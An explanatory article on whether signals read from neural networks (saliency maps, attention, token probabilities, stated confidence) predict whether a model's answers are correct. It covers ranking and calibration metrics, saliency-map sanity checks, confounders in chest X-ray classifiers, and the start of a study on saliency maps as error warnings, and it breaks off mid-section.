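# When an intuitive internal signal fails to predict whether a model is correct, and how researchers noticed

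## What it means for a signal to predict correctness

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. The trained program, usually called a model, may sort chest X-rays by disease, answer questions about photographs or write text. All such models make mistakes, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. People who rely on a model therefore look for a signal, which is any number or picture, read from the model or stated in its output, that they take to show whether an answer is right. Examples include a heatmap that highlights the diseased part of a lung and a chatbot's statement that it is 95% sure. A good signal would greatly reduce the work of oversight, which means deciding which outputs to accept, which to send to a human and which to block.

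Researchers test whether a signal predicts correctness by comparing it with a correctness label, which records whether each answer was right or wrong and is made independently of the signal. Signals that seem obvious can fail this test. For example, in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found practically no correlation between how tightly a model's attention focuses on one region of an image and whether its answer is right, although many people assume that tighter focus makes an answer more trustworthy.

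### Quantities people read from a model

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. For an image classifier, one backward pass through the network computes a gradient for every pixel. Plotting the sizes of these gradients produces the simplest kind of saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of the input most affect the output. Later methods add steps that make the picture cleaner. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed pixels into larger patterns. Chaszczewicz recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) that the inventors of these methods compared them mostly by eye, since nobody had a true map to check them against.

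Most language models, and many image models, contain attention components. Each component assigns weights to the positions in its input, which set how much it draws on each one and sum to 1. In an example that Chaszczewicz takes from earlier work, a model reads that John and Sandra both travelled to the garden, is asked "Where is Sandra?", and puts its largest weight on the word "garden". A reader naturally concludes that this word decided the answer. Researchers measure how widely the weights spread with attention entropy, −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on position i. Low entropy means concentrated attention. For example, four weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

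Each neuron or other unit in a network outputs a number for a given input, called its activation. The activations that represent the input at one layer form a list called the hidden state. Even in small language models, this list contains thousands of numbers, too many to judge by eye. Some researchers pick out one neuron that responds strongly. Others train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the hidden state, in this case whether the answer is right. The model doesn't change while the probe is trained. Unlike a heatmap, this kind of probe requires correctness labels for training.

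Language models also assign a probability to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that they output. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that an answer does not score low just because it is long. The result still depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored the same answers from five open models in different contexts. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Stated confidence is simpler to get, because the user just asks the model to write a probability. To measure self-consistency, the user runs the same question several times and records the share of runs that end in the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7.

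None of these quantities is calculated from the right answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, make this point formally for the entropy of a language model's answers, the spread of its probability over the possible answers. They define entropy from the model's own probabilities and correctness from an outside set of valid answers, and there is no prior reason for the two to move together. If a model divides its probability equally between Paris and Lyon as the capital of France and then shifts all of it to Lyon, its entropy drops to zero but its answer is wrong.

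The label therefore has to come from elsewhere, and its quality affects every result. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained X-ray classifiers on images from one American hospital, using labels text-mined from radiology reports. They also tested the classifiers on images from two hospitals in Hanoi, labelled by a consensus of five radiologists. The classifiers separated diseased from healthy images better there than at the American hospital, which the researchers attribute to cleaner labels. The label must also refer to the same answer as the signal. Kim and Kang kept the context in which the model had produced its answer but scored the dataset's reference answer instead, and the token probability dropped by 0.458 on average.

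### Four claims that people run together

Someone who cites a heatmap as a reason to trust a model's answer may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A signal can be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used, without predicting whether the model is correct. If an X-ray classifier relies on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its images, a faithful heatmap highlights the marker whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible output, but nothing guarantees that the output matches what the model did. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What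 LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested the faithfulness of a language model that forecasts events. They removed sources from the prompt and compared the forecast and the written reasoning before and after. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed and the reasoning did not. Such tests are indirect because nobody can observe a model's decision process itself, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

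A causal claim is the narrower claim that the part the signal points to affects the output. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means switching off part of a model, or by extension hiding part of its input, to see what changes. When Mann and colleagues masked the image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another, so attention mattered even though its shape did not predict correctness. A model may need those patches for both its right and wrong answers, in which case their importance cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A successful ablation also does not establish faithfulness, because a map can include one region that matters and leave out another that matters more.

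For oversight, the most important claim is that right answers tend to have higher values of the signal than wrong ones. If this holds, a reviewer with limited time can sort the answers by the signal and check those with the lowest values. A signal can rank answers well without explaining why they are right or wrong. For example, question length would work in a dataset where the longer questions happened to be harder.

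Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It matters when someone needs an actual probability, for instance to weigh the effort of a human check against the expected harm from an error. Calibration applies only to signals on a probability scale, so an attention entropy of 1.39 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Even signals between 0 and 1 can have an arbitrary scale. Models often report confidence on a skewed scale, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. For these reasons, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, judged stated confidence and self-consistency by ranking alone.

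### Measuring ranking and calibration

The usual measure of how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the signal tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

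Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than both wrong scores, while the 0.7 and the 0.4 are each higher than 0.3 but lower than 0.8. The right answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A tie would count as half. With so few pairs, reversing the order of one changes AUROC by 0.17, which is why researchers report an interval around AUROC as well as the value itself.

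If every score is halved, the right answers have 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the wrong ones have 0.4 and 0.15, and the same four pairs are in the correct order. AUROC depends only on order, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that no strictly increasing rescaling can change it. A correctly ordered pair therefore counts the same whether its scores are nearly equal or far apart.

Some studies instead report the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient with right answers coded as 1 and wrong answers as 0. It equals (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)), where M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores of right and wrong answers, s is the standard deviation of all the scores and p is the share of right answers. For the five answers this is (0.667 − 0.55)/0.232 × 0.49, or about 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Unlike AUROC, the correlation depends on the distances between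 scores, so squaring the five scores lowers it to 0.22 but leaves AUROC at 0.67. Both measures capture trends in one direction. If right answers had middling scores and wrong answers had very high or very low ones, either measure could be at chance level even though the signal was informative.

Calibration needs other measures, such as expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8 and an accuracy of two in three. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.35 and an accuracy of one in two. The weighted average gap is 0.14. If every score is halved, all five answers fall into the lower bin, with a mean of 0.31 and an accuracy of 0.6, and the error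 rises to 0.29. The result also depends on the choice of bins, at least in an example this small. A single bin for the original scores would have given an error of only 0.02.

The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, again coded 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. The score is 0.24 for the five answers and 0.31 after halving. Calibration and ranking both affect it, so a poor score could reflect a problem with either or both.

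The risk-coverage curve comes closest to how people would use a signal. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes keeping a chosen share of the most confident predictions (the coverage), deferring the rest, and recording the error rate among those kept (the risk). In the example, keeping only the top answer gives no errors. Keeping two gives an error rate of 50%, because the answer with 0.8 is wrong; three give 33%, four give 25% and all five give 40%. Discarding the lowest answer therefore lowers the error rate, but discarding the lowest three raises it above the rate for keeping all five. You can't tell this from the AUROC of 0.67.

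Averaging the error rate over the five levels of coverage gives an area under the curve of 0.30, where lower is better. Discarding answers at random would give 0.40 on average. A perfect signal would still give 0.13, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that the area depends on the model's overall error rate as well as on the ranking, so a weak model can have a high area even with a perfect signal. AUROC, by contrast, doesn't take into account how common errors are, so when they are rare, a signal with a respectable AUROC can still produce many false alarms for every real error.

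| Measure | What it responds to | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | order | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Point-biserial correlation | order and distance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | order and overall error rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected calibration error, two bins | calibration | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | calibration and order | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Calibration can also improve in real models while AUROC stays the same. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, used correctness labels to fit a small network that converts a raw score into a probability of being right. For Ministral-3-8B's stated confidence on trivia questions, the conversion cut the calibration error from 0.395 to 0.022 but left AUROC at 0.648. The converted confidence was much more accurate as a probability,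 but no better at distinguishing errors from correct answers. In the extreme case, if all five answers in the example get a confidence of 0.6, which is exactly their accuracy, the calibration error is zero, but AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied.

A signal can also be worse calibrated than another and still be better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Kim and Kang tested 20 combinations of model and dataset. On average, stated confidence had a worse calibration error than token probability after a bare question (0.433 against 0.309) but a better AUROC (0.702 against 0.568). Someone sorting answers for review should therefore have preferred stated confidence, although comparing the signals on calibration alone would have led them to pick token probability.

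Srey and colleagues also proved that the information a signal carries about correctness limits its AUROC. Write C for the correctness label, S for the signal, p for the share of right answers and I(C,S) for their mutual information, which measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about C. Then |AUROC − 1/2| ≤ √(I(C,S) / (2p(1 − p))). With half the answers right and a mutual information of 0.01, AUROC cannot exceed 0.64. They call the underlying problem proxy failure. The signal comes from the model's behaviour and is only incidentally linked to the truth, and where that link is weak, no conversion of the signal alone can reliably rank right answers above wrong ones.

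### Results that hold only where someone measured them

Each of these figures describes only the answers used to compute it. Distribution shift, a difference between the data researchers tested a signal on and the data people use it on, can damage ranking, calibration or both. A threshold can fail even when the signal still ranks answers well. Chapagai and colleagues saw this in their disease classifiers. They set the threshold for reporting edema (fluid in the lungs) at the original hospital, where one model caught 42% of the cases. The scores shifted on images from Stanford Hospital, and the same threshold caught under 1% of cases there, although the score still ranked images with edema above images without it at an AUROC of over 0.82.

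The model can change as well as the data. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of language models taken at different points in training. For one model, Marin 8B, self-consistency reached an AUROC of 0.886 on quiz questions, about the same as the 0.890 reached by a method trained on labels from the snapshots being tested. They then kept only the questions that one snapshot answered correctly and another did not. On these, self-consistency fell to 0.760 and the trained method to 0.825. A signal can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones here by tracking general difficulty, because both snapshots answer the same question. Part of the 0.886 therefore probably came from telling easy questions from hard ones, which stops being useful when the model learns something new.

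### Why intuitive signals tempt people

Much of the appeal of internal signals is practical. A model already computes attention weights and token probabilities when it answers, and a gradient map requires only one extra backward pass. A correctness label may take the time of five radiologists. Internal signals are also available when the model is in use, where they are needed because there are no correctness labels. However, testing whether a signal predicts correctness still requires labels.

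Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that a striking graphic can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it depicts the model faithfully. They wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into a hypothesis, state what outcome would count against it, and test it on more than a few chosen examples.

The signals also resemble looking and hesitating in people, which do carry information. Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012), in *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, filmed the hands of two people as they answered a visual question by moving a marble to one of two holes. Observers who saw only these movements rated each person's confidence, and gave lower ratings to slower movements. Their ratings also distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones better than chance, though less well than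 the two people's own confidence did.

People also tend to read a machine's pause as a sign of thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants worked with the same language model, and each was randomly assigned a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its replies began. The experimenters' software added the wait, so its length had nothing to do with the reply. Participants still often took it for deliberation, and those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did.

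## Saliency maps that look right for untrained models and for models that generalise badly

If the bright pixels of a saliency map lie on the bird in a photo, the model seems to have recognised the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of trained and untrained networks. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models with better maps also do better on new data.

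### How a gradient map is computed

An image classifier turns an input x, a list of pixel values, into a score S for each class. The gradient map for "bird" plots ∂S/∂x, the gradient of the bird score with respect to each pixel. In a linear model with S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2) for every input, so the map is the list of weights. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, and the gradient passes only through units with positive inputs. People often plot the map in absolute values, which hides the sign, so 3 and −2 both appear as bright pixels.

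A plain gradient can miss something important. If the bird score has levelled off, so that a slightly clearer beak no longer raises it, the gradient at the beak is close to zero even though the model needs the beak. The method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, and moving in a straight line to the real image. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images:

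(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

A simpler related method, gradient × input, multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel values. Guided Backprop instead changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the coarser map from Grad-CAM.

### Randomising weights and labels

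Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a saliency map can only help someone find faults in a trained network if the map changes when random numbers replace the weights, which hold everything the network has learned. They randomised one layer after another from the output down to the input, redrawing the map for the same image after each step. In a variant, they randomised only one layer. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

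In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 was as likely to be labelled 2 as 7, and trained a network until it reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps with the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by value and compares the rankings. They computed it once with signed values and once with absolute values. For the photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches by their mean, variance and covariance, and a measure that compares the directions of local edges. As a control, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and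 all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps however much of the network was random. In one example, the network estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The Guided Backprop maps from the trained network and from one with entirely random weights are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from them which network was able to estimate an age. In the label test, the Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant.

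With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. Similarity measures that ignore sign, or respond mainly to structure, stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplication by the input explains the difference. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient, so a white digit on a black background shows up in the map even if the gradient is pure noise.

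Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication. The integrated-gradients maps of an Inception network then looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity to the original was about half of what it had been with the multiplication. In BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, the maps changed under randomisation with or without the multiplication. Each word enters the model as a list of numbers, and the positive and negative contributions within the list tend to cancel when the method adds them into one score per word.

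Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model and no training, but its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants. A very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results shows why. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to nearby positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area, these positions are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map, even if the filter weights are random. A viewer who knows that the photograph contains a bird sees the bird's outline in the map and may take it for the reason behind the model's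 answer.

Neither test checks whether individual predictions are correct. A method passes if its maps depend on the model, which they can do even when the model is bad or its answer is wrong. Gradient maps passed because they differed between the network trained on shuffled labels and the properly trained one, but nothing in either set of maps indicated which answers were wrong. A failed test is more informative, because a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network contains no visible trace of what the trained one learned. Such a map might still predict errors to some extent, for instance if photographs with few clear edges are harder to classify.

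### Objections to the randomisation test

The choice of images may partly explain the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit image contains a single object on an empty background, and that ImageNet photographs often have one centred object too. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too, because the rest of the image is empty. The two maps then agree because of the task, so their agreement is weak evidence about the method.

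They put this in terms of causal inference. The task influences both the trained model and the images used for the comparison, so it confounds the effect of the model on the map. To remove the confounding, one has to average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and model M (S denoted a class score above), Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model. The 2018 test corresponds to including only natural tasks in the sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew what a correct map would look like. In one, they removed the lower half of 50% of the digits, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network had to identify the digit while another had to identify the shape. A third used pairs of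 photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label.

On these tasks, the Guided Backprop maps of trained networks looked clearly different from those of random networks, and in the tasks with two objects they highlighted the one that mattered. Guided Backprop is therefore not always independent of the model, although the 2018 results had suggested it was. The evidence is a visual comparison of maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute a claim of complete independence. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that nobody should explain a model with a map that doesn't depend on it. They worry that once the tasks are fair, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass the test, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

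The way of scoring has a flaw as well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the formula for structural similarity, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that draws random noise would therefore get an excellent score, since its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Plain gradients in deep networks are rather noisy, and some of their good result may come from the noise.

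Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's layers are randomised from the top down. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on the lake, so the lake should be dark in the maps from both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left many of the output scores similar. When they instead covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the change in the output, Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation tests.

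Researchers still use the randomisation tests, but as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for a given purpose. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the weight test to a method called SplitLRP as one of its diagnostics. After the weights in the last three feed-forward layers of an image network were randomised, the new maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some of this stability may be legitimate by Binder and colleagues' argument, since the layers below kept their weights.

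### Map overlap and accuracy on shifted data

Maps that depend on the model could still be useful for finding models that will fail elsewhere. Viviano and colleagues began their work believing this, as did other researchers in medical imaging. Suppose that most of the ill patients in a training set come from one hospital, whose X-rays have a recognisable look. A model can then score well by recognising the hospital, but it will fail when the link between hospital and disease, called a confounder, changes. Earlier researchers had seen heatmaps that highlighted the patient's shoulder when the task concerned the heart or lungs, and took this as a sign of the problem.

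If bad saliency maps and bad generalisation have the same cause, training a model to ignore everything outside the relevant region should improve both. Viviano and colleagues tested this on three datasets with an 18-layer network, repeating each final experiment from ten random starting points.

They designed the first dataset themselves. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the model had to predict how many. All 500 training images also contained a small box, which was in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The positions were reversed in the validation and test images, so a model that relied on the box would get all of those images wrong.

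The second dataset combined chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the ill patients came from PadChest and 10% from the American collection, and the test set reversed these proportions. The training and test sets each had equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and equal numbers of images from each source. The third dataset had the same 90/10 link between pneumonia and the view, which is the direction the X-ray beam passed through the patient (front to back or back to front).

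The pneumonia images had boxes marking the affected areas. For the heart images, the researchers used a circular mask that excluded the edges, where the two collections differed most visibly. Overlap with this mask measures agreement with a reasonable guess about where the confounder lies, so it is weaker evidence than overlap with a marked lesion.

They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

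- Masked training shows the network only images in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
- ActDiff, their own method, shows it the full and the masked image and penalises differences between the two hidden states.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell the two kinds of hidden state apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it from succeeding.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
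- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) does the same with the sum of the log probabilities of the classes.

They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU). They selected the map's brightest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of them. Because the selection and the mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.33 means that about half of the brightest pixels lie inside the mask. They measured accuracy by AUROC, here called task AUROC, which compares the disease scores of ill and healthy patients rather than a signal's values for right and wrong answers.

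The belief held on the crosses. Ordinary training gave a task AUROC of zero, as expected, and higher overlap went with higher accuracy across all the training runs. Even here, masked training was an exception. Networks trained this way solved the task, although their average map still highlighted the box, which they could not have learned to use because they had never seen one during training.

On the X-rays, overlap often failed to predict accuracy. The table gives averages on the test sets with the reversed link, using integrated-gradients maps to measure overlap.

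| Training | Hospital link: task AUROC | Hospital link: overlap | View link: task AUROC | View link: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The clearest case is ActDiff with the view link. Ordinary training gave a task AUROC of 0.20, far below chance, because the network relied on the view and the link had reversed. ActDiff raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02, and the share of the brightest pixels that lay inside the boxes fell from about 10% to about 4%. The overlap was already low, but anyone choosing between these two models by their maps would have picked the one that tended to rank ill patients below healthy ones. GradMask gave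 higher overlap than ActDiff, but its AUROC was no better than chance.

The hospital results are more mixed. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUROC and overlap, but AUROC rose by only 0.03 and 0.04, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. Masked training had the highest AUROC with far less overlap than either. Across the six rows, the correlation between AUROC and overlap is about 0.5 for the hospital link and −0.1 for the view link. Six averages are too few to establish much either way, so these results show that overlap is an unreliable guide to generalisation, but not that the two are never related.

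Even without a confounder, GradMask improved the saliency maps on the heart images, raising the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUROC barely changed (0.93 to 0.94). On the pneumonia images without a confounder, ActDiff, which is also meant to correct the maps, lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60.

It is doubtful that ActDiff's penalty produced its large gain. Viviano and colleagues had chosen each method's settings on validation images with the reversed link. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same link as the training images, and with a fixed penalty weight, ActDiff scored 0.33 on the test set and ordinary training scored 0.37. In a wider search for settings, ActDiff reached 0.71 with a penalty weight of about 10⁻¹², compared with a weight of 1.6 in the main experiment. They suspect that even a tiny weight has a strong effect when the masks are small.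 But the learning rate (the size of each training step) was also several hundred times lower than in ordinary training, which could explain the gain equally well. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching a network to ignore the background makes it generalise, though it does show that one network can generalise much better than another while its map agrees less with the marked areas.

Viviano and colleagues name further limits. Their samples were small, the shifts between training and test data were large, and apart from the crosses they studied only medical images. Confounders can also lie inside the mask, and none of the five methods is guaranteed to remove them there. If the view changes how the lungs look, a network can use the view while its saliency map still highlights the lungs. Filters learned inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns outside it, which could explain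 why even the corrected networks had bright pixels in the wrong places.

All these comparisons are between whole models, so they don't show whether the images with misplaced maps are the ones a given model gets wrong, which a doctor with one X-ray needs to know. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues averaged the maps of right and wrong predictions separately. The averages looked obviously different for the crosses but showed no clear pattern for the X-rays. Comparing averages by eye could easily miss differences between individual images. Chapagai and colleagues later tested whether maps could warn of individual errors.

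### Attempts to correct the maps since 2025

Accurate models can have misplaced saliency maps even when nobody has added an artificial confounder to the data. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained 11 image models on three datasets and drew maps with five methods. On X-rays of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung, the models reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.87, but only 1% to 3% of the brightest pixels in the maps lay inside the areas marked by experts. These areas cover 1.4% of the image on average, so pixels picked at random would have done about as well. When Cedro and Chlebus tested the same methods on photographs of pets, the maps changed clearly after the models' weights were randomised, so passing that test did not ensure sensible maps on the X-rays. The low overlap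 may mean that the models used confounders, but it may also mean that the maps were slightly off, because with such small targets a slightly misplaced map also scores close to zero.

Developers can now train a network to place much more of its saliency map in a chosen region. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four networks to recognise 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays and penalised any strong Grad-CAM signal outside the boxes radiologists had drawn for each abnormality. The share of the map inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625 in one network and by similar amounts in the other three. Mean average precision, a measure of how well the disease scores rank the images, rose by 0.03 to 0.07 in three networks and barely changed in the fourth. These small gains may be due to chance, since each network was trained only once per setting. The test images also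 came from the same collection as the training images, so the results don't show whether the gains would hold at a new hospital. Faruqui and Dubey caution that better alignment is not direct evidence of what causes a prediction, since they used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to score them.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested more directly whether correcting a model's saliency map also corrects the model. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three confounders: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the test images, the confounder was random. Training that penalised misplaced maps raised the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.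 Methods that instead used the masks to change the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The best of these also trained the network on the clothing alone, much like Viviano and colleagues' masked training. All these gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the strength of each method was chosen by its accuracy on the test images.

Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the success of such training "cannot be inferred from rationale agreement alone", where the rationale is the region a person has marked. Cutting out the background helped most with the coloured square and with strongly linked backgrounds. It worked less well and less consistently against the colour cast, which tints both the clothing and its surroundings. A network can therefore rely on the tint even when its map lies entirely on the clothing.

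## Saliency maps as error warnings at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap can indicate that an individual prediction is wrong, both at the hospital that supplied their training images and at other hospitals.

Earlier studies in radiology had mostly checked whether heatmaps were in the right place. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of pneumothorax and pneumonia. They checked whether the maps located the abnormality, passed the weight-randomisation test, and stayed similar when they retrained the network or changed its design. Every method failed at least one of these tests. They also averaged all the boxes marking pneumonia in the training and validation images into a single map, which they used for every patient. This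 map located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods.

Even a map that is often misplaced could warn of errors, if it were more misplaced when the prediction is wrong.

### Reducing a heatmap to one number

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and combines them using attention. They tested the networks on 21,834 X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks decided whether each of 12 findings (eight at Stanford) was present, which makes 303,768 decisions per network. The researchers use "flag" to mean a decision that a finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital, so there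 were many errors for a good warning signal to detect.

They drew Grad-CAM maps for every decision. On up to 500 X-rays per site, they also used two slower methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides random combinations of image regions, here 1,000 times, and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. Each region's weight in that model sets its brightness in the map. The version of SHAP they used works like integrated gradients but uses 50 other X-rays as baselines instead of a black image.

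To compare thousands of maps, they calculated the anatomical enrichment of each one:

E = (share of the map's total brightness inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest region covers 50% of the image and contains 80% of the brightness, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. If another hospital crops its X-rays more tightly, so that the chest region covers 64% of the image, the same 80% gives an E of 1.25.

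The chest region combines software-drawn outlines of the lungs and heart, with a small border added. On average, it contained at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. The measure is coarse, since a map centred on the healthy lung can score as high as one centred on the diseased lung. But a finer measure would require knowing where the disease is, which nobody knows when the model is in use.

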